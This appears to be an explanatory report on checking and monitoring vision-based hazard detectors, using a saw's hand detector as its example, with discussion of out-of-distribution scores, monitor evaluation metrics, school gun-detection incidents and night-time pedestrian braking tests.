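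Synthetic tests can still be informative if someone checks them against reality. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated tests of detectors reproduced many of the trends in real tests, but add that any conclusion depends on how faithful the simulation is. The workshop can check its synthetic tests by staging real versions of a sample of its edited frames.

The sample should include frames where the detector found the edited hand as well as frames where it missed it, because re-creating only the misses would not reveal failures that the edited frames didn't predict. Suppose the workshop picks ten of each and re-creates all 20 with a real glove and the same person, position and light. If the detector misses the real hand in only three of the ten frames where it missed the edited one, testing on edited frames exaggerates the problem. If it also misses the real hand in one of the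 ten frames where it found the edited one, testing on edited frames fails to reveal some real failures too.

Even if the detector found ten out of ten real hands that it was expected to find based on the edited images, it could still miss up to 26% of such hands, assuming the frames are independent.

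## Recognising inputs the monitor was not prepared for

The tests so far cover only conditions that someone thought to list. Eventually an operator will have a bandaged thumb, or wear gloves the same yellow as the pine boards, and the detector may return no box. As a second check, a model monitor could examine each frame, or the detector's internal features, and drop the blade when they differ too much from the training data. This helps only if the monitor rejects frames on which the detector fails and accepts most of the others.

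### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

Most methods of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection reduce each input to one number and compare that number with a threshold. Four such scores are standard, and *MM++* (2026) still uses all four as baselines for a newer method. Two of them need only the logits z₁ to z_K, the raw scores that a network gives its K classes:

- The highest softmax probability is the largest value of exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
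- The energy score is log Σ_j exp(z_j). Again, a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

The others use the feature vector f, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input:

- The Mahalanobis distance is the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c). Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together.
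- The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from f to the k-th closest stored training vector, usually after scaling all vectors to length 1.

Logits of 2 and 0 give a highest softmax probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy scores are 2.1 and 12.1, so only the energy separates the weak response from the strong one. This doesn't help the saw monitor, because a detector whose only class is "hand" normally gives each box a single logit. Both scores can then be calculated from the confidence that the monitor already uses, so any new information has to come from the detector's features.

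Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, called FPR95. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For scores based on logits, FPR95 averaged more than 60%.

No score is reliably the best. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) reports results for a network that learned to name bird species in instalments. With 5 instalments, the energy score let through 59.7% of unfamiliar images and the softmax score 66.2%. With 20 instalments, the energy score did worse, letting through 76.9% against 67.9% for softmax. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 methods to 56 differently trained versions of one network design, and found that a network's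 accuracy does not reliably predict how well OOD detection works on it. A workshop that retrains its detector therefore has to retest the second check, even if the detector has improved.

A saw couldn't run at the usual benchmark threshold, which rejects 5% of familiar frames. At ten frames per second, that is 1,800 rejected frames an hour.

### Forty feature vectors in 768 dimensions

Suppose the workshop uses a medium-sized feature network that describes each region with 768 numbers. The workshop's 20 training frames show 40 hands, which gives 40 vectors for estimating a 768 × 768 covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of that matrix, but the matrix has no inverse. After the mean is subtracted, the 40 vectors add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the other 39, and the matrix has a rank of at most 39. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at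 least 729 directions, and the formula would divide by zero.

The usual repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix S with the identity matrix I:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ) S + λ v I

v is the average variance per dimension, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Every direction now has a variance of at least λv, so the inverse exists.

The drawback is that 729 of the variances are made up. S has a total variance of 768v in 39 directions, or about 19.7v each. With λ = 0.1, an average observed direction gets a variance of 17.8v and each unobserved one gets 0.1v, so the same deviation adds 178 times as much to the score in an unobserved direction. A new hand will deviate a little in nearly all of the unobserved directions, so the monitor may reject it even if it is ordinary. With λ = 0.5 the factor is 21. With λ = 1 every direction gets the same variance, which removes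 the imbalance but also discards the information from the 40 vectors about how hands vary from one direction to another.

The training vectors have no component in the unobserved directions, so their scores are misleadingly low. A threshold based on those scores would reject far too many new frames. The workshop has to set the threshold using frames of hands from other sessions, for instance with the conformal method it used for the alarm threshold.

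Heavy shrinkage may still be the right choice. Li and colleagues moved the covariance of ImageNet features towards the identity matrix in steps, and each step worsened the fit to the training data but improved the detection of unfamiliar images. They had far more than 40 images, though, so this may not carry over to the workshop.

The nearest-neighbour distance is attractive for small sets because it needs no matrix. But with 40 vectors from two sessions, it largely measures how closely a new image resembles images from those two days. An ordinary glove in new lighting could be further from its nearest stored vector than an unfamiliar glove in the old lighting.

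### Features the network had no reason to learn

A harder problem would remain even with millions of training images, because a network may not learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, and then showed it dogs. They used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each image's features were from those of the training classes. Its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input is rated more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The network had not been trained to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

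Li and colleagues argue that feature distances and softmax scores measure the wrong thing for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Distances measure how unusual an input's features are, and softmax scores measure how uncertain the network is between its classes. An input from a completely different source can have ordinary features and still receive a confident label.

Detection improves with larger networks, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, using features from the largest network they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data. The classifier still had an error of more than 5% on a difficult test. For several smaller networks, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images,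 and directions that suited one collection could make detection worse on another.

If the yellow glove's features match those for pine, the frame will get a normal score for the same reason that the detector misses the glove.

### A missed hand has no box

Most OOD research concerns classifiers, which give an answer for every image. A detector that misses a hand returns no box for it, which leaves no confidence or box features to score. Dario and colleagues note that very few OOD methods exist for object detection. VOS, one of the better-known methods, also works on box features.

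The monitor could score the whole frame instead. That works for a dim lamp, a dusty lens or a knocked camera, because these change the entire picture. But a hand may cover only 2% of the frame, so an unfamiliar glove barely affects an average over the whole image.

Scoring the frame patch by patch avoids this dilution. The monitor could compare each patch with patches stored from the workshop's 500 frames without hands. It would then flag both a bare hand and a yellow glove as unfamiliar. It would also flag a new kind of board, a pencil or sunlight on the table, and false alarms could be frequent because the operator puts boards on the table all day.

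The monitor can also check whether detections are consistent over time. A real hand can leave the picture only at its edge or under something. If the box around a hand disappears in the middle of the table, the monitor can treat the hand as still there until the detector finds it again. This would catch a hand that the detector lost on its way to the blade, but not one that it never found.

Training a separate model to predict misses, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, would address the problem directly, but the workshop lacks the data for it.

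### Training with invented outliers

If real unfamiliar inputs are scarce, the developer can supply substitutes. Outlier exposure adds a second penalty to the training of a classifier:

L = E_in[ CE(f(x), y) ] + α E_out[ CE(f(x′), u) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong label. The first term is the ordinary training loss on an image x with label y. In the second, x′ is an outlier and the target u gives every class the same probability, so the network learns to spread its predictions evenly across the classes for outliers. α sets the weight of the second term.

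Li and colleagues trained a small network on ten everyday classes, using pictures of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The network also became worse at classifying the original ten classes when the images' appearance changed, with accuracy more than 10% lower than after ordinary training. The better detection would not be worth that loss at a saw, where the detector needs to cope with dust and dim light.

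They also tried giving outliers a class of their own. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "something else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, because they resemble cups, but often failed with hamsters and mice. The method therefore generalised beyond the outliers used in training, but only to similar objects.

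VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, draws points from the sparse outer regions, and trains the detector to separate them from real objects. The covariance problem returns for the workshop, because without shrinkage every virtual outlier would differ from the 40 hands only in the 39 directions in which those hands already vary, and not in the other 729.

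Pasting is a third source of outliers. In factory inspection, CutPaste moves patches of an image to new places, and DRAEM blends in foreign textures. The results resemble scratches or stains, but rarely a product with an extra part.

A hand in an unusual glove is still a hand, so pictures of it belong in a hazard monitor's ordinary training set, with a box around the hand. If somebody adds them to the outliers instead, training will lower the detector's confidence in the cases that the second check was meant to catch. Pictures of rags and hoses are safer outliers.

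### Missing parts and darker pictures

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested how well such checks work when the lighting or camera position changes. A logical anomaly is a product with a missing, extra or wrongly combined part, such as two pushpins in a compartment meant for one. The test used photographs of five kinds of product. They left each image unchanged, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15%, as if the camera had moved back. They assigned these seven conditions at random and averaged the results over 100 assignments.

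The two best existing methods, CSAD and SALAD, score an image at least partly by its distance from normal examples. Efe and Temizel instead trained a classifier on normal images and synthetic anomalies. A person described each product, a language model used the description to list 20 kinds of fault, and an image editor added those faults to normal images. People then removed bad edits with help from a vision-language model. Their anomaly score is 1 minus the total softmax probability of the normal classes.

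| Method | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 57.3 | 54.3 |
| New classifier, full training | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| New classifier, no darkening or shrinking in training | 93.2 | 92.5 |

The last row matters most. The full training recipe randomly darkened and shrank images over the same ranges as the test, so the classifier could have done well simply because it had been trained on those changes. Efe and Temizel removed them, along with related changes such as contrast, and the score still fell by only 0.7 points under mixed conditions. Training still included blur and noise, which may account for some of the robustness.

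Efe and Temizel suspect that the comparison with normal pictures causes the result. If those pictures all have the same lighting, a dark picture is far from them whether or not a part is missing. Synthetic anomalies alone can't explain the result, because CSAD and SALAD were also trained on them.

The test faults were real, so the classifier learned something from the edited faults that carried over to real ones. But Efe and Temizel did not separately test it on kinds of real fault that they had not generated. They also darkened images artificially, without adding the extra noise a camera produces in poor light.

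The table also gives some idea of how well vision-language models work with few or no examples. AnomalyCLIP, which uses no pictures of the product, was barely better than chance. LogSAD stores features of normal pictures and checks rules based on proposals from GPT-4V, which was given a few normal images and a description of the product's constraints. LogSAD did much better, but its score still fell 15 points when the conditions varied.

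SALAD lost most of its points because its scores shifted with the lighting, and a separate threshold for each lighting condition could recover some of the loss. CSAD lost most of its points even among pictures with the same lighting, where changing the threshold cannot help. A workshop that compares patches with its 500 empty frames should therefore record more empty frames at every light level, then check which of the two problems it has.

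### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, because the inputs a model gets wrong are not the same as the unfamiliar ones. They propose out-of-model-scope detection, which counts a rejection as correct only if the model was wrong.

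One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. An OOD detector that rejected every brightened image and accepted every ordinary one would discard about four correct classifications for each wrong one, and would miss all the network's errors on ordinary images.

They simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 combinations of network and test set to see how much this matters. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, so that any answer the network gave was wrong, but even then it usually missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse when the images were altered versions of familiar classes.

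In practice the figure could be much higher than 7%, because it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 1% of inputs show new classes and the network gets 6.3% of the rest wrong, 1,000 inputs produce about 72 errors. The perfect OOD detector catches 10 of them, or about 14%.

Guérin and colleagues also improved a simple monitor by fitting it only to the training examples that the network classified correctly. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision. The workshop can do the same by leaving out of the monitor's training data any hand that its detector misses.

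### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for judging a model monitor. In their simplest form, each is a share of all frames:

- Safety gain is the share where the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the frame.
- Residual hazard is the share where the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the frame.
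- Availability cost is the share where the model is right and the monitor rejects the frame.

The full definitions replace these counts with rewards for safety and for useful work, so missing a hand beside the blade can matter more than missing one at the far edge of the table.

Here is an invented test with 1,000 frames, of which the detector gets 100 wrong:

| Monitor | Wrong frames rejected | Right frames rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
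|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Rejects 15% at random | 15 | 135 | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.135 |
| Rejects 15%, well chosen | 60 | 90 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. Any monitor can increase its safety gain by rejecting more frames, so the fair comparison is with a monitor that rejects the same number of frames at random.

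In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) compared a random monitor with several that predict from the weather, time of day and image quality whether a detector will miss a car. When they counted only misses that could cause a crash with a stopped car ahead, their own monitor had a safety gain of zero. A neural network caught about 85% of those misses, but it rejected 77% of all images. The random monitor caught 40% while rejecting 43%.

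These figures are rough because the test contained only about a dozen such misses. The table also has a problem, since safety gain and residual hazard add up to different totals for different monitors. The totals should match if all the monitors processed the same images with the same detector.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the same measures to compare all three types of model monitor on one task. A small real-time detector had to find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. The detector was counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, drew a box with an overlap below 0.7, or added a false box.

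- The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range of a normal approach.
- The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected images with extreme values compared with the training set.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor took the features of each detected box from near the end of the network. It rejected the image if they fell outside the ranges it had stored for correct detections.

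In the table, the last column is the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
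| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

All three together rejected nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Their safety gain was 0.097, and rejecting 41% of the images at random would have given about 0.082.

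Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance by itself. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, nearly twice the overall rate. The three monitors' combined gain is almost the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because monitors that rejected unrelated images at random would produce much the same result.

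They then applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor was not involved here, because corrupting an image doesn't change the aircraft's position. Each cell below gives safety gain / residual hazard / availability cost.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | OOD monitor | OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.043 / 0.572 | 0.066 / 0.215 / 0.085 |
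| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 / 0.000 / 0.579 | 0.094 / 0.327 / 0.116 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

The OOD monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero in six of the 15 damaged sets. In all six it rejected at least 99.8% of the images, so it effectively turned the system off. That is reasonable under strong noise, where the detector failed on 82% of images, but less so in strong fog, where the detector was still right 71% of the time. The monitor accepted most images with medium-strength frosted blur, presumably because the blur left the four measured properties close to normal.

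The OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors under strong noise. One likely reason is that it checks the features of the boxes the detector returns, and a detector that misses the runway may not return any boxes. Combining the two monitors helped most with frosted blur, where the safety gain at medium strength rose to 0.112, but the residual hazard was still 0.275.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. The workshop can still run its checks in the same order. It would start with checks of the light and the camera that need little computation, then check the detector's features only if the picture is normal.

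### A monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on a robot

A model monitor that predicts errors needs examples of errors, and simulation can supply them safely. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAFECAST* with robots that pick up objects by following written instructions phrased like speech. At every step, a small network estimates the risk that the attempt will fail from the internal state of the robot's control model. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold that changes during the attempt.

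One version of this network was trained entirely on simulated attempts. Its threshold was set using attempts by a physical robot, including some with extra objects on the table or reworded instructions. Its F1, averaged over nine threshold settings, was 0.523 on the physical robot. A version trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of physical attempts scored 0.478.

Simulation therefore helped, but both scores are low. About 58% of the attempts on the same robot failed, so a monitor that always predicts failure would have an F1 of 0.732. Even the full method, trained partly on physical attempts and set to its most sensitive threshold, reached 0.665. With a second control model, the full method scored higher than always predicting failure, by 0.805 to 0.765.

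F1 does not count the successful attempts that a monitor correctly allows to continue, so it can overrate a monitor that always raises an alarm. A robot that stopped on every attempt would be useless whatever its F1. The comparison still shows that these monitors missed a large share of the failures at most settings.

When Rajaprakash and colleagues added many further changes in training, such as different lighting and table textures, the results were generally worse than with extra objects and rewording alone. Their alarm threshold, like the saw's, loses its formal guarantee when conditions change.

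For the saw, the equivalent would be to run the detector on thousands of rendered or edited hands, train a small network to predict which ones the detector misses, and set the network's threshold on real frames. Those frames would have to include some misses, and the workshop may have only a few.

### When a stop is worth its cost

If one hand a year slid towards the blade and the detector missed 10% of such hands, there would be 0.1 injuries a year on average. A second check that caught 60% of the misses would reduce this to 0.04.

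If the check causes one false stop per hour of sawing and the saw runs for 1,000 hours a year, the operator gets about 17,000 ruined cuts for each injury prevented. One false stop an hour is optimistic. The OMS monitor in the runway experiment had an availability cost of 0.066. At that rate, the saw's monitor would reject about 2,400 good frames an hour.

If the operator switches the whole system off, the detector's protection goes too, and every slip ends in an injury. With the system off for a share q of the sawing time, the expected number of injuries a year is

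0.04 × (1 − q) + 1 × q.

This exceeds 0.1 once q is above 6.25%. So if the false stops lead the operator to switch the system off for more than about one hour in 16, the saw is more dangerous with the second check than with the detector alone. Drivers face a similar nuisance. Salvi and colleagues note that false rejections lead to frequent requests to take the wheel.

Rejection works best for problems that last. A failing lamp, a dirty lens or a shifted camera affects every frame for minutes or days, so the monitor can average over several seconds and check before the blade starts. A false alarm then causes a short delay rather than a lost cut, and a correct one shows the operator what to clean or repair. Ferreira and colleagues point out that noise removal or a backup sensor can help with a faulty camera, but not with a familiar object that has new attributes.

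The yellow glove belongs to the second kind. It appears suddenly, fills a small part of the picture and leaves no time for averaging, and none of the scores above has been shown to detect it at a tolerable rate of false stops. Until one has, the monitor can save such frames without stopping the blade. Someone can review them at the end of each week and draw boxes around any hands, so that the next version of the detector is trained on images of the glove.

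## What happened with monitors in use

Gun-detection cameras in American schools are hazard monitors in everyday use, and their developers face the same shortage of training images as the workshop. Footage of the moments before a shooting is rare, and websites take most of it down. Public knowledge of these systems comes largely from two incidents, the lawsuits that followed and one state investigation. Automatic braking for pedestrians has had more careful tests, including two that changed only the light and the pedestrian's clothes.

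### Guns on a fishing line

Vice's *Gun detection AI is being trained with homemade active shooter videos*, from late 2020, describes how two companies made up for a lack of footage. Arcarithm, a military contractor in Alabama, bought the ten best-selling firearm models in the United States. Its staff hung them from a motorised fishing line in a green room and took about 5,000 pictures of each. Programmers replaced the green background with fields, forests and streets, added rain, snow or fog, and randomly distorted the images, producing 30,000 to 50,000 composites per weapon.

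Omnilert, a Virginia company that had launched its Gun Detect software that October, trained it on a wider mixture of data. According to its chief executive, Dave Fraser, this included simulated hold-ups made with video-game technology, Hollywood films, and clips of employees walking around their homes with real and toy guns. The company also tested the software on the homemade clips. A good score on them would be weak evidence that the software works in a school corridor, because the training and test sets both contain employees posing as gunmen.

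Arcarithm's staff tested their detector by staging raids on their own offices with airsoft guns, much as the workshop stages reaches with the blade removed. The company had no buyers outside the US military at the time, so we can't learn anything about detectors in schools from its composites.

Omnilert now describes its training very differently. According to its undated web page *Organic AI Training Wins Everyday Over Synthetic and Hybrid Approaches*, the system uses no synthetic data, and its dataset has grown over seven years with footage from thousands of real cameras. Those seven years must include late 2020, when Fraser described the simulations and films. The company may have since discarded that material, or it may count staged clips as real because real cameras recorded them.

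The same page criticises green-screen training. A detector trained on floating guns can learn to rely on parts of the gun that a hand would cover, and actors pasted into an office never walk behind the desk or cast a shadow on it. These faults are plausible, and composites of hands have them too. But Omnilert competes with companies such as ZeroEyes, which advertises its green-screen lab, and the page supports its criticism with no measurements. The only test it mentions is by Evolv, another security company, whose vice-president praised the accuracy and low false positive rate but gave no figures.

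### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student and wounding others. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras but raised no alert before the shooting began. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the company says this was because the gunman was not close enough to the cameras.

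A handgun can take up very few pixels in a camera's picture. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree angle. At a distance of 10 metres it shows a width of 20 metres, so a handgun 20 centimetres long is about 19 pixels long. At 20 metres the handgun is about 10 pixels long, and the hand holding it hides part of it.

A survivor sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. The complaint alleges that Omnilert did not warn schools how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible. It also alleges that the installer may have positioned the cameras badly. Nobody has established these claims in court, as Matthews noted in November in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

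This was a miss for the people in the cafeteria whatever the reason, but a developer needs to know the reason to decide what to change. If the gun was large and clear in some frame and the detector returned no box, different training pictures might have helped. If it was never more than a few pixels long, the school needed cameras in other places. It isn't clear from the company's explanation or the complaint which of these happened.

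The miss rate also can't be estimated from this case. With one miss in one attack, the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval assumes the attack was selected at random, whereas Antioch is well known partly because the system missed.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, the same company's software flagged a 16-year-old who was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the images and forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

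| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Simpson (2026) summarises the students' complaint in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. According to the complaint, eight officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched four teenagers. They found no weapon.

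Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the software reacted to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", and not just to the bag, according to the Baltimore Banner. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson instead blamed the image, including the light on the bag. On either account, an ordinary hand and object appeared in a rare configuration that looked like a drawn gun.

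The police came even though the officials had corrected the software's mistake within two minutes. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal had opened the video from a text message, paused it and zoomed in, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police. Fifteen people had received the notification, though most had no part in deciding how to respond. The school system said it had trained its administrators in person, but had no attendance records to prove it.

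The superintendent and Omnilert both maintained that the system had worked as intended, according to Government Technology. That is fair in a narrow sense, because the design allows for false alarms and relies on people to catch them. But this makes those people and their phones part of the monitor, so a test of the detector alone would have left out the part that failed. The inspector general recommended that staff use the company's app, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format, and that the district review how many people receive them.

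The complaint also alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. A score that is accurate in testing can be far too high in a school. If a developer calibrates the scores on test images in which half the objects are guns, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. But if only one in 1,000 objects the software examines at a school is a gun, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Omnilert (2024) itself advised against relying on the network's raw confidence levels in a talk to engineers about false alarms.

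The incidents at Antioch and Kenwood do not show that synthetic training images caused the errors. Omnilert denies using any, and the public accounts do not identify the training data for the versions running at the two schools. Detectors trained only on real photographs also miss small objects and mistake harmless ones for the target. To show that synthetic images were the cause, someone would have to train the detector with and without them and run both versions on the same footage.

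### Fifty false alarms a day

If a gun detector raised one false alarm per 1,000 camera-hours, a camera running 10 hours a day would give one about every 100 days. A school that tried five cameras for two weeks would have an even chance of seeing no false alarms.

A large school district might have 5,000 cameras running 10 hours a day, or 50,000 camera-hours. At one false alarm per 1,000 camera-hours, it would get 50 false alarms a day and 9,000 over a 180-day school year. If two people a year carried a visible gun past a camera and the detector caught both, two of the 9,002 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one per 4.5 million camera-hours.

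Baltimore County's figures suggest that the example is realistic. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to such a call. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff were sent thousands of alerts. Even 2,000 alerts would imply about 50,000 flags in two years, or nearly 70 a day, if the 96% applies to the whole period. The district had 9,500 cameras, according to the inspector general.

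In their complaint, the students describe more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. The inspector general's figures don't quite support that, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't show how many guns the software missed.

In the invented district, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.98% of the time. After several thousand harmless umbrellas and phones, even a careful reviewer tends to see a blurred dark shape as another phone. If the detector finds 90% of visible guns and the reviewer forwards 90% of those, the system catches 81%. If habit lowers the reviewer's share to 60%, the system catches 54% with the same detector. A reviewer who forwarded just 1% of the false alarms would send the police to a school 90 times a year.

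There is little direct evidence on whether frequent or false alerts make people take later ones less seriously. After the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, a committee of the state legislature found that lockdown alerts had become very frequent and that some staff may therefore not have realised the threat was imminent (Education Week, 2022). Those alerts did not come from a gun detector. Daniel Lawrence, who studied crime-detection technology at the Urban Institute, told Vice that police also take alerts less seriously when many are false. A district could measure the effect by adding staged alarms to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they forward.

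Alarms have continued since Kenwood. On 7 November 2025, police searched Parkville High School in the same county after an Omnilert alert and found no threat, according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*. A year later, a Pennsylvania high school switched off its weapons detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). That system, Wi-AI, appears not to use cameras, so the case isn't evidence about image detectors, but it does show that repeated false alarms can lead an institution to turn a monitor off.

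Monitors have also had successes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. In a case from Omnilert's 2024 talk, the company's staff verified two sets of detections within 11 and 9 seconds and stayed in contact with the dispatcher, and the officers knew on arrival that the weapon was probably a BB gun. The encounter ended calmly. Omnilert picked this example itself, but it is a useful contrast with Kenwood, where the officers did not have the reviewers' latest judgement.

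### Automatic braking and reflective clothing

Automatic emergency braking is easier to test, because a tester can send a mannequin across the road as often as necessary. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing at night. All three had forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar.

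The mannequin started from either side of the road, under three levels of street lighting (0, 10 and 20 lux) and in four outfits, which made 24 conditions with low beams. Two more conditions tested black clothing with high beams and no street lighting. Kidd and Spivey ran up to three trials per condition, and skipped the third if the first two showed almost no braking or an almost complete stop. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact with low beams, where 100% means that the car avoided the mannequin. Where there are three figures, they are for 0, 10 and 20 lux.

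| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none without street lighting, some with it | 30% / 31% / 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket over black | 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |
| White | some with street lighting | about 34% at every level | 100% |

The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. Kidd and Spivey chose the mix of outfits and lighting, so these rates don't estimate how often the cars would hit people at night. They tested one car of each model and did no significance tests. Repeated runs with the same car, mannequin and outfit are also more like frames from one session than independent trials.

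The strips were 3 centimetres wide and sat on the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. But the Mazda, which braked at least a little for plain black clothing at every light level, did not brake at all once the strips were added. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human form, but they did not test this. They also mention the camera hardware as a possible cause.

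The institute's standard night-time test had not revealed the problem. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the CR-V had earlier earned an "advanced" rating and the Forester the top rating, "superior". The mannequins in that test always wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for mannequins may encourage developers to build systems that work mainly on those mannequins, and they recommend varying the clothes.

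The study does not report how the manufacturers trained these systems, and there is no reason to assume that they had only a few labelled pedestrians or relied on synthetic images. It is therefore evidence about how changed appearance affects finished products, but it can't show what few-shot training does. The result is still worrying for the workshop, because a commercial system can miss a whole person because of an outfit, and the workshop's own detector was trained on 40 views of hands.

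Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent cloth, which might avoid the problem. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, tested four newer cars with a mannequin in such an outfit. Each car made five runs per condition at 40 km/h, with low beams and no street lighting at night. The table shows how many of the night runs ended with the car avoiding the mannequin.

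| Car | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord, 2024 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry, 2025 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu, 2025 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
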